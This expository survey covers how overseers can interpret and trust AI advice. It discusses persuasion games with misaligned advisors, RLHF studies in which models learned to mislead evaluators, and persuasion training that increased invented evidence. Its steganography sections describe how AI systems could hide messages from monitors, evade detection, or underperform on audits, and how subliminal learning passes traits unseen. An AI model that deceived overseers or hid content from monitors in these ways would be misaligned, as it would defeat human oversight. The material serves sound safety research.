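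*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) applies Bayesian persuasion to a person advised by a misaligned AI system. The state of the world is a string of *n* bits. The person guesses every bit and scores a point for each correct guess. The system has access to the whole string, and its goal is for the person to guess 1 as often as possible. For example, the person might judge whether each of six parts of a plan is safe, when the system's goal is to get all six approved.

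Let R₀ be the person's expected score without advice, and R_max the highest expected score that any signalling rule can give the person while still being the best rule for the system. Yachbes and Tardos prove that

R_max ≤ (n + R₀)/2.

The advice can close at most half the gap between the person's score without it, R₀, and a perfect score. Guessing the likelier value of each bit gives R₀ ≥ *n*/2, so R_max / R₀ can't exceed 3/2.

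The proof first limits the combined score. A wrong guess of 1 gives the system a point at the person's expense, so their expected scores together can't exceed *n* plus the expected number of true 1s. The proof then finds a score the system can guarantee itself. The system can draw a second string at random from the same distribution and tell the person that the truth is one of the two. The person then considers both strings equally likely and can be led to guess 1 wherever either has a 1. The system's best rule must score at least this well, so the person's expected score can't exceed the combined limit minus this amount.

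The bound of 3/2 is an upper limit on the person's benefit. If the bits are independent, the person gains nothing, because the system can treat each bit as the prosecutor treats a defendant, revealing just enough to make a guess of 1 reasonable.

The person can gain when the bits are related, because a message that makes one bit look like a 1 may reveal another. In a six-bit example, the person expects 3.1 correct guesses alone and 3.9 with the system's advice, a ratio of 39/31 ≈ 1.26. One of the system's four messages reveals four bits with certainty. On average, the person guesses 1 on five bits, but only 2.9 of them are 1. Yachbes and Tardos leave open whether any case has a ratio between 39/31 and 3/2.

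Such a system's superior knowledge is therefore a poor guide to how useful its advice is to the person relying on it. In this model, the person never does worse with advice than without it, but only because they know the system's goal and signalling rule and reason perfectly about both.

### Relaxing the assumptions

An overseer who doesn't know the size of the bias can't tell how much to trust a report. In the cluster example with *b* = 0.05, an operator who allocates whatever the system asks for loses about 0.0024 on average, compared with 0.016 in the most informative equilibrium. When the bias is this small, letting the system decide is better than trying to outguess it. With *b* = 0.5, the same operator loses 0.167, twice as much as if they ignored the system.

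Laboratory experiments reported in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* confirmed the theory's prediction that less information gets through as interests diverge, and average payoffs were close to those of the most informative equilibrium. But the human senders consistently revealed more than predicted, perhaps because they were reluctant to lie. An overseer can't assume that a trained system shares that reluctance.

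Adding a second speaker can help. Wolitzky describes an equilibrium in which two advisers tell the truth because the receiver responds to any disagreement with an action that is bad for both, so an adviser who lies alone ends up worse off. However, two copies of one model might tell the same lie, and the receiver would see no disagreement to punish. Yachbes and Tardos cite a 2025 result by Collina and others that relies instead on differences between the systems. If the person's goals are close to a weighted mixture of the goals of several misaligned systems, competition between those systems can serve the person about as well as a perfectly aligned system would.

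An overseer might also learn more by asking a system which of two plans is riskier than by asking whether one is safe, provided the system's interests don't depend on which plan the overseer chooses. Wolitzky gives a similar example of a seller with two goods who only wants to make a sale. The buyer learns nothing from the seller's claim that a good is excellent, but the seller has no reason to lie about which good is better. If the buyer's values for each good and for not buying are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer benefits too.

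Finally, overseers can often check some of what they hear. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and, at the other, models in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. Even a little checking may help. Wolitzky reports that in the example with uniform states and squared losses, a vanishingly small cost of lying rules out every equilibrium except the most informative one, if larger claims go with larger states and lead to larger actions.

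### Training on human approval

Training can give a system a bias that its developers never intended. If the reward is a person's approval, the system gains from any message that wins approval, true or not. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes people worse at judging a model's answers. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

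The researchers trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The reward came from a program that imitated human judgements, either of similar arguments or of chatbot answers in general. In the other task, the model wrote programs. A pilot study had found that people usually checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests.

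The researchers then had 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judge 250 outputs from each model before and after training, without telling them which was which. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
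| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly changed. After training, they invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

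However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original study's code. The program that scored the answers wasn't given the story, so it couldn't determine which answer was right. The model being trained was given only the beginning, which in 86 to 88 per cent of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both and trained a newer model that could reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, but they doubted that this explained most of the effect.

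*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that withholding the story from the scorer realistically imitates people who lack time to check a long document, and that many companies also have to shorten their inputs.

Researchers agree that the evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the models were trained, but disagree about whether ordinary training would have the same effect. If the scorer can't tell right answers from wrong ones, training can only improve persuasiveness. Wen and colleagues' own comparison supports this explanation, because models trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products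 trained on user feedback.

### Models trained to persuade

More recent experiments reward persuasion directly, usually with another model as the audience. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small model trained to persuade one audience model also became more persuasive to two models from other developers, so it had learned more than the weaknesses of the model it trained with.

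In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in votes came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. On simulated social media, a 7.5 per cent increase in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. Deception and disinformation increased even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

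In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) built a version of the prosecutor's problem in which the prosecutor can lie. They used records of 1,221 trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small model argued for conviction over three turns, and a larger model played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The small model's reward was the change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

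With a juror that started at 10 per cent, training the smaller of two prosecutor models raised the average shift in the juror's belief from 49 to 86 percentage points. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge can't be shifted on average like this, because a rational receiver's beliefs after hearing the evidence must average out to an accurate starting belief. The juror's 10 per cent was an assigned attitude, not an accurate estimate, so some movement was reasonable, but invented evidence should not have contributed to it.

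Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, and the reward did not distinguish them from invention. Cheap-talk theory assumes that the speaker knows the truth, which was only partly the case here. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their own invented claims were true, versions from later in training were worse at recognising the same inventions, and all versions did worse when asked in the middle of the argument. A system can therefore mislead its audience without representing its claims as false. Training models to detect inventions did not reliably make them more honest. Combining guidance on acceptable methods, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for misconduct worked best.

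### Training against a weaker checker

Another approach rewards a model for answers that a weaker reader can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why this might be necessary. A model trained on grade-school mathematics with a reward only for correct final answers became accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

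Their alternative is a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns two roles. As the helpful prover, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As the sneaky prover, it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

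The verifier should accept the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and reject wrong ones from any prover of the same kind (soundness). This differs from cheap talk because the known answers give the verifier independent evidence, and the prover must adapt to a checking rule that is already in place.

Over the rounds, people got faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct. The sneaky prover's errors became harder for people to spot, although this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The results also depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover's, measured by the computing power used to train each. Training worked when the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size but was unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the two were the same size,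 the verifier didn't become harder to fool and the prover's solutions were hard to read.

The method needs problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues tested it only on simple mathematics. It also reduced accuracy, an effect they call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the model trained with this method was correct about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the model trained only to be correct.

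Kim and Lee avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. The first learns to solve problems, and the second learns to rewrite the first model's solutions so that a small verifier can check them, without changing the answer. During training, the second model loses reward if it makes a wrong answer convincing. In their tests, the solver got 57.0 per cent of problems right. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9 per cent of the time, compared with 22.3 per cent for an ordinary prover-verifier game. The ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may account for some of the difference.

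Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. Even if people do, a rewritten solution can only help an overseer judge the answer. It doesn't have to describe how the solver reached that answer, so it can't replace the original chain of thought as evidence of what the solver was doing.

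## Hidden content in readable messages

A message may contain hidden content for another reader even if an overseer understands every word and confirms that it is true. Steganography is the practice of placing content in an innocent-looking message so that only a receiver who knows the scheme can use it. The standard illustration is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. In the version in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000), Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. A warden reads all their messages and will move them to a high-security prison at any sign of a hidden one. They succeed if Alice gets information to Bob without making the warden suspicious.

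An overseer who reads what one AI system writes to another is in the position of the warden in the prisoners' problem, who reads Alice's messages to Bob and tries to detect hidden content. A model that reads back its own chain of thought is both Alice, the sender, and Bob, the receiver.

Suppose an AI system truthfully reports that a computing job finished at noon, and in the same report secretly tells a second system that nobody is checking the logs. Hiding a message inside a readable one is called steganography. It differs from lying because nothing in the report is false. It also differs from vagueness, which withholds detail from every reader, because the second system learns more from the report than the operator does. Encryption would hide the meaning of the message but reveal that there was a secret, so the operator could refuse to pass it on. Language drift is harder to distinguish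 from steganography because it also leaves outsiders less informed than a co-trained partner. But a drifted word has lost its ordinary meaning, as "punk" did when it came to stand for "child", while the report keeps its ordinary meaning and has a second one.

### The warden's statistical test

Cachin treats the warden's task as a choice between two explanations for a message: either Alice wrote it innocently, or it is loaded, meaning that she hid something in it. Let P_C(*x*) be the probability of message *x* when she writes innocently and P_S(*x*) its probability when she hides something. The security of her scheme depends on the relative entropy between the two, which is another name for the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

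D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)].

The scheme is ε-secure if D is at most ε. It is perfectly secure if D is zero, so that every message is as common among loaded messages as among innocent ones. "Secure" here means hard for the warden to detect, so an overseer wants D to be large.

Suppose half of Alice's innocent letters mention the weather, compared with 80 per cent of her loaded ones, and the letters don't differ in any other way. D is then ½ log₂(0.5/0.8) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.32 bits. By Cachin's bound, a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss a loaded letter with probability at least 2^(−D), which is 80 per cent here. If the letters are independent and Alice hides something in all of them or none, this minimum falls to 11 per cent after ten letters and about 1 per cent after 20. Under perfect security, it stays at 100 per cent however many letters the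 warden reads.

This definition normally assumes that everyone involved knows the probabilities of ordinary messages and of messages with hidden content. Cachin warns that the theory is only as good as its description of real messages. A well-encrypted letter looks like random digits, so it would be perfectly secure in a prison where people normally sent each other random digits, but no real warden would allow prisoners to send such messages.

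In their paper on steganography, Anwar and colleagues explain why overseers can't apply this test to AI reasoning. To find out what innocent reasoning looks like, overseers would need a sample they knew was free of hidden content, and they have no way to identify one. Normal reasoning also varies between models and training methods, so a sample from one model may be a poor standard for another. Asking a second model whether the text looks suspicious doesn't solve the problem, because odd vocabulary like o3's may be harmless and text with hidden content may look ordinary.

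### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues instead compare how much a message helps two readers. The receiver may know the scheme. The sentinel is a trusted reader of similar ability who does not. An auditor gives both of them a task with known answers and scores them with and without the message. The improvement in a reader's best score is the message's usable information for that reader, which they write as I_rec for the receiver and I_sen for the sentinel. The steganographic gap is

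Δ = I_rec − I_sen,

and its normalised form, which applies when the message helps the receiver, is

Δ̃ = Δ / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec.

A positive gap means that the message has content the receiver can use and the sentinel can't. Suppose the readers answer multiple-choice questions.

| Reader | Accuracy without the message | Accuracy with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 40% | 90% | 50 points |
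| Sentinel | 40% | 50% | 10 points |

The gap is 40 points and the normalised gap is 40/50 = 0.8, so four fifths of the receiver's benefit from the message is unavailable to the sentinel.

The statistical test is a special case of this comparison, in which the task is to tell loaded messages from innocent ones. If half of Alice's letters are loaded, a sentinel who checks whether each one mentions the weather will be right 65 per cent of the time. Bob, who knows which letters are loaded, is always right. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the sentinel gains 15 points over guessing and Bob gains 50, and the normalised gap is (50 − 15)/50 = 0.7. Under perfect security, the sentinel could do no better than guess, and the gap would be 1.

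The method requires that the auditor can show both readers the same message and can observe their responses without letting them do harm. A chain of thought usually meets both conditions. If auditors suspect that a model is hiding content from its overseers in its reasoning, that model is also the receiver.

### How the measure performed

Current models have only limited steganographic ability, so Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on hidden content they created themselves. In one test, the receiver saw reasoning in plain text, while the sentinel saw a copy with some of the words in cipher. When both readers were the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words in cipher to 1 with all of them. When the sentinel was a smaller model and few words were in cipher, the gap was negative, because the smaller model was worse at the tasks without the reasoning and gained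 more from it.

In another test, the researchers trained models to track a series of coin flips. One model used two private codewords, a second used those two plus two more, and a third used none.

| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | No codewords | 0.92 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |
| Two codewords | No codewords | 0.70 |
| No codewords | No codewords | 0.01 |

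The sentinels in the second and third rows each faced two unfamiliar codewords, but one lost much more than the other. Counting unfamiliar words therefore does not adequately replace testing what a reader can do. When a sentinel had more time to reason, the gap was smaller and the sentinel worked out the codewords' meanings more often.

More advanced sentinels aren't always better at recovering hidden content. After Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in cipher, sentinels based on GPT-4.1 recovered more of the content than sentinels based on the newer GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models from the same family may share tendencies that help with decoding, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards may have interfered.

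The result also depends on the task. With one set of partly enciphered texts, the gap was close to zero when readers had to answer the original question, because the numbers they needed were still legible. The gap was much larger when they had to say whether the text mentioned being evaluated.

Some codes produce no gap because any capable reader can use them. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide each case from its own summary. The applicant's nationality determined the right decision, but the model lost reward for mentioning it. The summaries came to indicate the decision through their tone. The original model was right about 88 per cent of the time when given these summaries, as often as the trained model. The signal was therefore not hidden by this definition, though a person reading only for financial facts could have missed it.

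### False alarms and blind spots

A positive gap doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide something, since a sentinel can do badly for other reasons. In a further experiment with loan summaries, the gap was between 27 and 52 points for each of six kinds of hidden signal. For one signal, the sentinel was right only 48 per cent of the time, partly because the summaries were in a style it had not seen in training. Asking it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding raised this to 65 per cent. Comparing several sentinels can help, because a gap that persists with very capable sentinels is less likely to come from a lack of ability.

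The opposite error occurs when the receiver scores below its true ability, which makes the gap too small. It might do so deliberately if it recognised the test.

Anwar and colleagues also prove that for any finite list of tasks, there is a possible message with no gap on those tasks and a positive gap on some other task. A message can also have no gap during an audit but a positive gap later, if the receiver then knows something that was missing from the audit. A gap of zero is therefore evidence only about the tasks and circumstances that the auditor tested. By design, the measure excludes hidden content that is irrelevant to the task, such as a mark that identifies which company's model wrote a text.

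### Hidden details in generated maps

Because the gap depends only on what readers can do, it can be positive even when nobody intended to hide anything. For example, Lazaridou and colleagues let a speaker choose among human-written captions. If we treat people as equally able readers, the gap between the trained partner and people was −4 points when training could change only the choice of caption. It rose to 8 points, or 0.17 in normalised form, when training could also change how both agents processed images.

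An early image-translation system hid much more. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the system on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, *F*, turned a photograph *x* into a map, and another, *G*, turned the map back into a photograph. Training rewarded maps that looked real and also reduced

‖G(F(x)) − x‖,

the difference between the restored photograph and the original. An ordinary map can't satisfy both demands, because it doesn't show details such as the colour of a roof or the position of a tree.

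The restored photographs were nevertheless almost identical to the originals. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared perfectly, although the map showed only solid grey there. *F* had learned to store the missing details in variations too faint for a person to see. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to the map changed the restored photograph almost as much as stronger noise did, and ordinary JPEG compression of the map ruined the photograph. Smoother changes to the map, closer to what a person would notice, had little effect.

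The system was rewarded for accurate restoration, which required information that a normal map leaves out, and the check on appearance didn't detect the faint variations that encoded it. Training gives natural language autoencoders a similar incentive, because it rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises unusual text. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the system a separate place to store the extra details, so that it would not need to hide them in the map.

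### Subliminal learning

Training data can also transmit something that no one reading it would notice. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an example in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, and the researchers discard any reply that contains anything else.
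3. A student, which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists.
4. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

After training on the teacher's numbers, the student often names the teacher's favourite animal more frequently than before. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers, and showed that misaligned behaviour could also pass to a student this way. Developers who train models on text from other models may therefore fail to stop a trait from spreading even if they remove every visible reference to it.

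Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the effect to a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when researchers add it to the model's activations. They calculate the teacher's vector as

v = average of [h(trait instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)],

where *h* is the activation and *x* ranges over the requests for numbers. Adding *v* to the model's activations has much the same effect as giving it the instruction. It also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in ways peculiar to that model. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires a similar vector, and with it the preference for the animal.

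When Blank and colleagues removed *v* from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of the behaviour. Their account also explains why the effect usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, since different models represent the same concept differently.

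Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the numbers have a meaningful connection with the animal. A model that loves cats might, for instance, write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. The researchers added random noise to a model's weights, the internal values that training adjusts, and used the altered model as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful associations, but the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. This suggests that the connection depends largely on accidental details of how the model was built, which a person could not discover by reading the numbers.

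Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about how students learn from a teacher that was given an instruction. Hadley and Gultepe found a steering vector in students only when they had used one to bias the teacher. However, they looked for a vector derived from asking the model to talk about the animal, while Blank and colleagues measured the change that the instruction itself produced. The two papers also used mostly different models. These differences may explain part of the disagreement, but Hadley and Gultepe also failed to learn a working vector directly from the instructed teacher's data.

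### How fragile the effect is

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to the model without changing its original weights. The add-on's rank limits how complex its changes can be. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when training adjusted all the model's weights. Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

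The effect also depends on context. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, students named a wolf in 50.4 per cent of answers when the test included the same standard instruction as their training, but in only 12.9 per cent when it included none. The rate before training was 8.9 per cent. Results vary even for the same model. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students named the target animal almost every time. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's training service, whose method is undisclosed, so it is unclear how far these limits apply there.

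What the student learns may also differ from the teacher's instruction. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often become more likely to name related traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh et al., 2026) compared students whose teachers loved cats with students whose teachers hated them. Asked which animal they loved, the two groups named a cat in 42 and 39 per cent of answers, compared with 8 per cent for the original model. Both groups had picked up the topic of cats, but the second group had mostly not picked up the hatred. The teacher's attitude mattered much more for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65 per cent of answers if their teacher loved it and 3 per cent if their teacher hated it.

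### Finding the trait in the data

A student that learns nothing is poor evidence that its training data are harmless. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched the data directly for the teacher's instruction. If *x* is a request, *y* the teacher's reply and *s* a possible instruction, the search looks for the *s* that minimises

E[ −log p(y | x, s) ],

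which is the instruction that makes the replies most probable. They prove that the true instruction gives the lowest value if there is unlimited data and nobody has filtered it. Real datasets are finite and filtered, but their method still named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs.

It also found the trait in some data that hadn't passed it on to students. When Hu and colleagues changed how the students trained, some models that had shown no subliminal learning picked up the trait. They also report cases of traits passing between different models, so choosing a student from another developer doesn't fully protect against this.

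The method first searches for an input, not necessarily in words, that makes the original model likely to write the same numbers. It then asks that model to put the input into words. In a comparison, GPT-5.4-mini proposed instructions after seeing examples of the data and the scores of its earlier guesses. It never named the right animal in 20 runs.

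## Whether meaning can be recovered without a shared language

A reader who doesn't know a sender's code can try to work it out by comparing messages with the situations in which the sender uses them. Field linguists do this with untranslated languages. Philosophers disagree about whether even a complete record of such comparisons would settle what the words mean.

### Quine's field linguist

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist notes down "rabbit", and later finds that people assent to "Gavagai?" when a rabbit is in view and dissent when there isn't one. Quine argued that this does not establish that the word means "rabbit":

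1. The only evidence for a translation is how people use and respond to sentences in circumstances that others can observe.
2. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are the attached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Anyone who points to one of these also points to the others.
3. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate the local phrase for "is the same as". Someone who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit part" can translate the phrase as "belongs to the same animal as" and predict the same answers.
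4. Conflicting translations can therefore fit all the evidence there could ever be.
5. There is nothing more to meaning than such evidence could settle.

Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, a thesis known as the indeterminacy of translation. But he thought the linguist could safely translate the whole utterance as something like "There's a rabbit", which is enough for a hunter.

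In the third step, as in the relabelling proof for natural language autoencoders, a change in one place cancels a change in another. Critics often reject the fifth premise because there may be facts that no evidence can settle. Overseers also have evidence that the first premise excludes, because they can inspect and alter a model's activations, though they then have to interpret what they find.

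Donald Davidson argued in *Radical Interpretation* (1973) that an interpreter has to start with an assumption about the speaker, because what people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, and the interpreter knows neither. His principle of charity is to assume that speakers are mostly right by the interpreter's own standards, and to choose meanings that make most of the sentences they accept true. This rules out many translations. Davidson thought that more than one would still fit, but that the choice between them was harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

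The principle of charity would help the operator of the computing jobs if the operator can sometimes check the jobs directly. If the system sends D for nearly every job that the operator can see has failed, D probably means "failed", whatever the card says. But applying charity means comparing the messages with what the operator believes. If some jobs fail in a way that the operator can't see, and the system reports them correctly, the operator will treat those reports as errors or, if there are enough of them, decide that D means something else.

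### Communicating to achieve a goal

Some misunderstandings go unnoticed. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) imagine a conversation in which Alice takes "left" to mean "right" and "clockwise" to mean "counter-clockwise". If nothing she and Bob say exposes the swap, both will find the conversation perfectly sensible. Juba and Sudan therefore ask whether Bob gets what he wanted from the conversation. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) develops this approach into a general theory. Juba explains in *Compatibility among Diversity* that the theory connects two of Weaver's three levels, the transmission of symbols and their effects, without going through the level of meaning.

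The theory uses these terms:

- The **user** is the party with something to achieve, and the **server** is the party whose help the user needs. In oversight, these could be the operator and the AI system.
- A **goal** consists of a description of how the environment can behave and a referee, which is a rule that judges success from the environment's states.
- A server is **helpful** if at least one user strategy would achieve the goal with it.
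- **Sensing** is a yes-or-no test of progress that the user can compute from what it observes.

Sensing must be safe, meaning that the user eventually gets a negative result if the goal is not being achieved. It must also be viable, meaning that some strategy for working with the server gets lasting positive results. A test that always returns a positive result is viable but unsafe, and one that always returns a negative result is safe but not viable.

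With such a test, the user can follow a universal strategy. The user lists every candidate way of dealing with the server and tries them in order. Each candidate gets a grace period, in which the effects of earlier mistakes can wear off, and the user then keeps it until the test gives a negative result. Safety ensures that the user eventually leaves a failing candidate, and viability ensures that the user keeps a suitable one. If the server is helpful and the list is complete, the user eventually reaches a candidate that works.

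Goldreich and colleagues describe two printers, one that prints each bit it receives and one that prints the opposite bit. No single strategy works with both if the user can't see the results. If the user learns whether each bit came out correctly, it can send bits unchanged and switch to sending their opposites after the first failure.

The operator of the computing jobs has 24 codes to try. Suppose that each state calls for a different action, and that a test an hour later reveals whether the operator took the right one. The operator uses one code until it leads to a wrong action and then tries the next, so the operator can make at most 23 mistakes. A code that is correct except for swapping "failed" and "awaiting approval" will take 25 reports on average to expose, because those states make up only 4 per cent of reports. The test would be unsafe if it checked only that the computer had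 accepted the operator's command, because the operator might then use the swapped code indefinitely.

### When the user must be able to check

Goldreich and colleagues prove that sensing is sufficient under fairly general conditions. The user must be able to list the candidate strategies, each with its own test. For every server in a given set, at least one candidate's test must be viable with that server and safe with the whole set. A universal strategy then achieves the goal with every server in the set.

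Whether sensing is also necessary depends on the goal. When a user pursues a goal over an endless series of sessions, success is defined as failing only a finite number of times. Some users can achieve this with a variety of servers and no meaningful feedback. A user with only one session has to know when to stop. According to Juba, a strategy for this case that works with every server in a set exists if and only if there is a sensing test that is safe for the set and viable with each server in it. The strategy's own stopping rule can serve as the test.

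*Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2008) shows that if a user's test is safe with a sufficiently broad set of helpful systems, it must also be safe with malicious ones. Suppose a malicious system could fool the test. We could then build a second system that treats this user the same way but helps anyone who begins each message with a certain prefix. The second system counts as helpful because some user could work with it, yet it fools the original user. An overseer who wants to work with any helpful system, whatever its language, therefore needs a test that malicious systems cannot fool.

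Juba and Sudan's original example shows how much such checking can achieve. Bob has limited computing power and wants answers from Alice, an extraterrestrial with unlimited computing power whose language he doesn't know. He can use her help on every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. For these problems, Bob can question Alice in a way that would almost certainly expose a false answer, so he tries one interpretation of her language after another until her answers pass. If her language could be any of a broad enough range, he can't reliably get her help with problems outside PSPACE, because he can't check her answers.

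### The cost of trying every interpretation

The number of candidate codes grows quickly. Ten symbols can be assigned to ten states in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. A server might also ignore every message that doesn't begin with a particular password, which the user can find only by trying possibilities. If the password has *k* binary digits and every round without it counts as a failure, then for some password the user will fail at least 2^(*k*−2) times, or about 262,000 times for 20 digits. Goldreich and colleagues use this argument to show that no universal strategy can do much better than their own across all such servers. They present the strategy as proof that success is possible and don't recommend implementing it.

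To reduce the overhead, the user needs to know something about the server. The simplest way is to try the most likely interpretations first. If the first guess is correct, there is no extra overhead, and if it is wrong, the user can still try the rest of the list. Juba describes a more formal version in which the server's designers had a certain population of users in mind. A user who samples strategies from a similar population will do about as well as a typical member, apart from a constant factor and a penalty for the difference between the populations. English probably reduces the overhead for language models and their readers in a similar way.

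The user can also search for changes to a known code instead of a whole code. Juba applies this to devices that must keep working after a network changes its message format, assuming that a short program can convert the old format to the new one. An overseer dealing with language drift is in a similar position. If training has swapped two of the ten symbols in a code the overseer used to know, there are only 45 possibilities to test.

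Simple strategies can also be easier to find. Juba and Vempala, in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, study goals in which each session lasts one round and the user learns the result immediately. They prove that finding a suitable strategy for such goals is the same problem as on-line learning, in which a program predicts the answer to each question, learns whether it was right and tries to limit its total mistakes. Here the server's message is the question, the user's reply is the prediction, and the user learns through sensing whether the reply was right.

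Algorithms for on-line learning can therefore be used as strategies for communication. If the right reply depends on whether a weighted sum of the message's features exceeds a threshold, the number of mistakes grows polynomially with the length of the strategy's description instead of exponentially. Few richer kinds of strategy can be learned this way, because yes-or-no feedback carries so little information. Juba and Vempala suggest using more detailed feedback, and Juba gives the example of telling the user how far off a reply was.

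### Learning from text alone

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines what a reader can learn from a large collection of messages without being able to act on them and see what happens. The paper responds to a debate about whether a language model could learn what computer code does by reading it. Programmers often include assertions in their code, such as a line stating that two expressions are equal, which provide indirect evidence about meaning.

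Their learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any context. It succeeds if it can represent each expression so that a second program, which can't ask questions, can determine which expressions have the same value in each context.

If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, the learner can always succeed. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the first string that has the same value. "2+2" and "4" then get the same representation. This reveals which expressions are equivalent, but not what they refer to. A reader could discover that an AI system uses "failed" interchangeably with "dead", and "pending" with "awaiting approval", without knowing which pair describes a job that has stopped running.

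The learner can fail when the value of an expression depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages in which the name M stands for an unknown number that may be infinite, and programs test whether a number *n* is less than M. Suppose the learner asks about every *n* up to 1,000 and finds that each is less than M. M could still be either 1,001 or infinite, and the test for *n* = 1,001 would give a different result in each case. Further questions only move this ambiguity to a larger number. The value of M works like a cryptographic key, because anyone who has it can easily interpret every program.

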